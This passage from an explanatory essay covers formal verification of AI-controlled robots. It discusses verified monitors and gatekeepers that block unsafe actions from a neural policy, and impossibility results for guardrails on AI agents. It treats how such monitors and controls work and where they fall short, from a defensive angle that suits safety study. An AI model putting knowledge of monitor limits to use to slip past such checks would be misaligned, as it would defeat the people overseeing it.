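Hatfield-Dodds considers a network with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools. He also criticises proofs that ignore rounding. The size objection applies to the vision-language-action models that some robots use, but less to a walking controller, whose network is much smaller.

Supporters would mostly avoid verifying the large network. In the simplex architecture, developers verify the monitor and the backup controller, and only need to know that the robot can still recover after the next couple of steps. This answers part of Dickson's objection that proofs cover only short periods. Even so, if every check ensures that the backup can take over, the robot stays safe as long as the model holds. Alternatively, developers can approve a system for a limited time and switch it to a safe mode if they can't verify it again.

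The same design helps with a policy that keeps learning. Retraining invalidates a proof about the old weights, but not a proof about a gatekeeper that would block unsafe actions from any policy. The developers must redo that proof only if they change the gatekeeper, or if the robot's body or surroundings no longer fit the model. For example, the proof would no longer hold if the brakes wore down and needed 0.4 metres to stop the robot instead of 0.25. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the robot in front of them matches the one described in the proof. Cryptographic methods can confirm which software it is running, as the essay suggests, but someone still has to inspect physical parts such as the brakes.

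AI could make proofs much easier to produce, and ARIA now bases its programme mainly on this prospect. Dickson expects this to help less than supporters hope, because he thinks many of the greatest difficulties lie in modelling and specification, before proving begins. Ammann agrees that as proofs become easier, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to examine carefully. She expects AI to help with these too, for example by finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

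For the delivery robot, the hardest assumption to justify may be that the gatekeeper has accurate information about where people are. A camera-based detector is usually another neural network, and no formula defines what a person looks like in every light and posture. The developers would have to rely on tests to find out how often it misses someone. A verified gatekeeper therefore narrows what the developers have to test, but they still need statistical evidence.

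### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics go further and argue that mathematics makes guarantees impossible. The relevant theorems are correct, but each leaves something open:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | One method that judges every possible program correctly | Proofs about particular programs, and methods that sometimes reject a safe one |
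| NP-hardness of verifying networks | Probably, one method that is fast on every network | Fast proofs for many networks |
| Unlearnability of requirements without a time limit | A number of trials that is enough in every environment | Requirements with a time limit, and proofs from a known model |

Undecidability goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies this kind of result to guardrails, programs that decide whether an AI agent's code may run. No guardrail can block every program with a certain dangerous behaviour and allow every program without it, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. A finite list of forbidden programs would also fail, because infinitely many programs behave in the same dangerous way.

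The theorem allows a guardrail that blocks everything dangerous and some harmless things. In the extreme case, a guardrail that blocks everything is perfectly safe but useless. The robot's gatekeeper can block less than that. For example, it might reject a safe shortcut because it can't prove the shortcut is safe, and the parcel would arrive a minute later.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that such caution limits what a system can do. Suppose a checker reads programs and outputs "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know", and is never wrong. A program runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker outputs "always stops" and stops at once otherwise. The checker can't output "always stops", because it would then be wrong, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the checker can work this out, but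 the checker can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a system that is never wrong, and that people accept as never wrong, can't solve every problem that people can.

They define these terms strictly and say that looser definitions may be enough in practice. The program in the proof is also unusual, because it contains the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A walking controller doesn't do this, and a checker that answers "don't know" for such programs can still be useful for robots.

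Undecidability also doesn't settle whether one particular policy is safe. It means that no single method can answer the question for every program, but the delivery robot's developers have only one network, with known weights. The Go1's network receives 48 numbers. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are about $10^{462}$ possible inputs, and the network turns each into an output after a fixed number of calculations. A computer could therefore, in principle, answer any exact question about a single output by checking every input. This would take far too long, so verifiers use bounds instead.

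Adding the robot's body and the building makes the question harder. Some systems combine continuous movement with sudden switches, such as feet landing, and no general method can decide for every such system whether it will ever reach a forbidden state. Developers can still settle individual cases, and the corridor proof took only a few lines. If they fail to prove that the delivery robot avoids people, a loose bound, a poor model of the feet or a detector that misses someone in a dark corridor is a much more likely reason than Turing's theorem.
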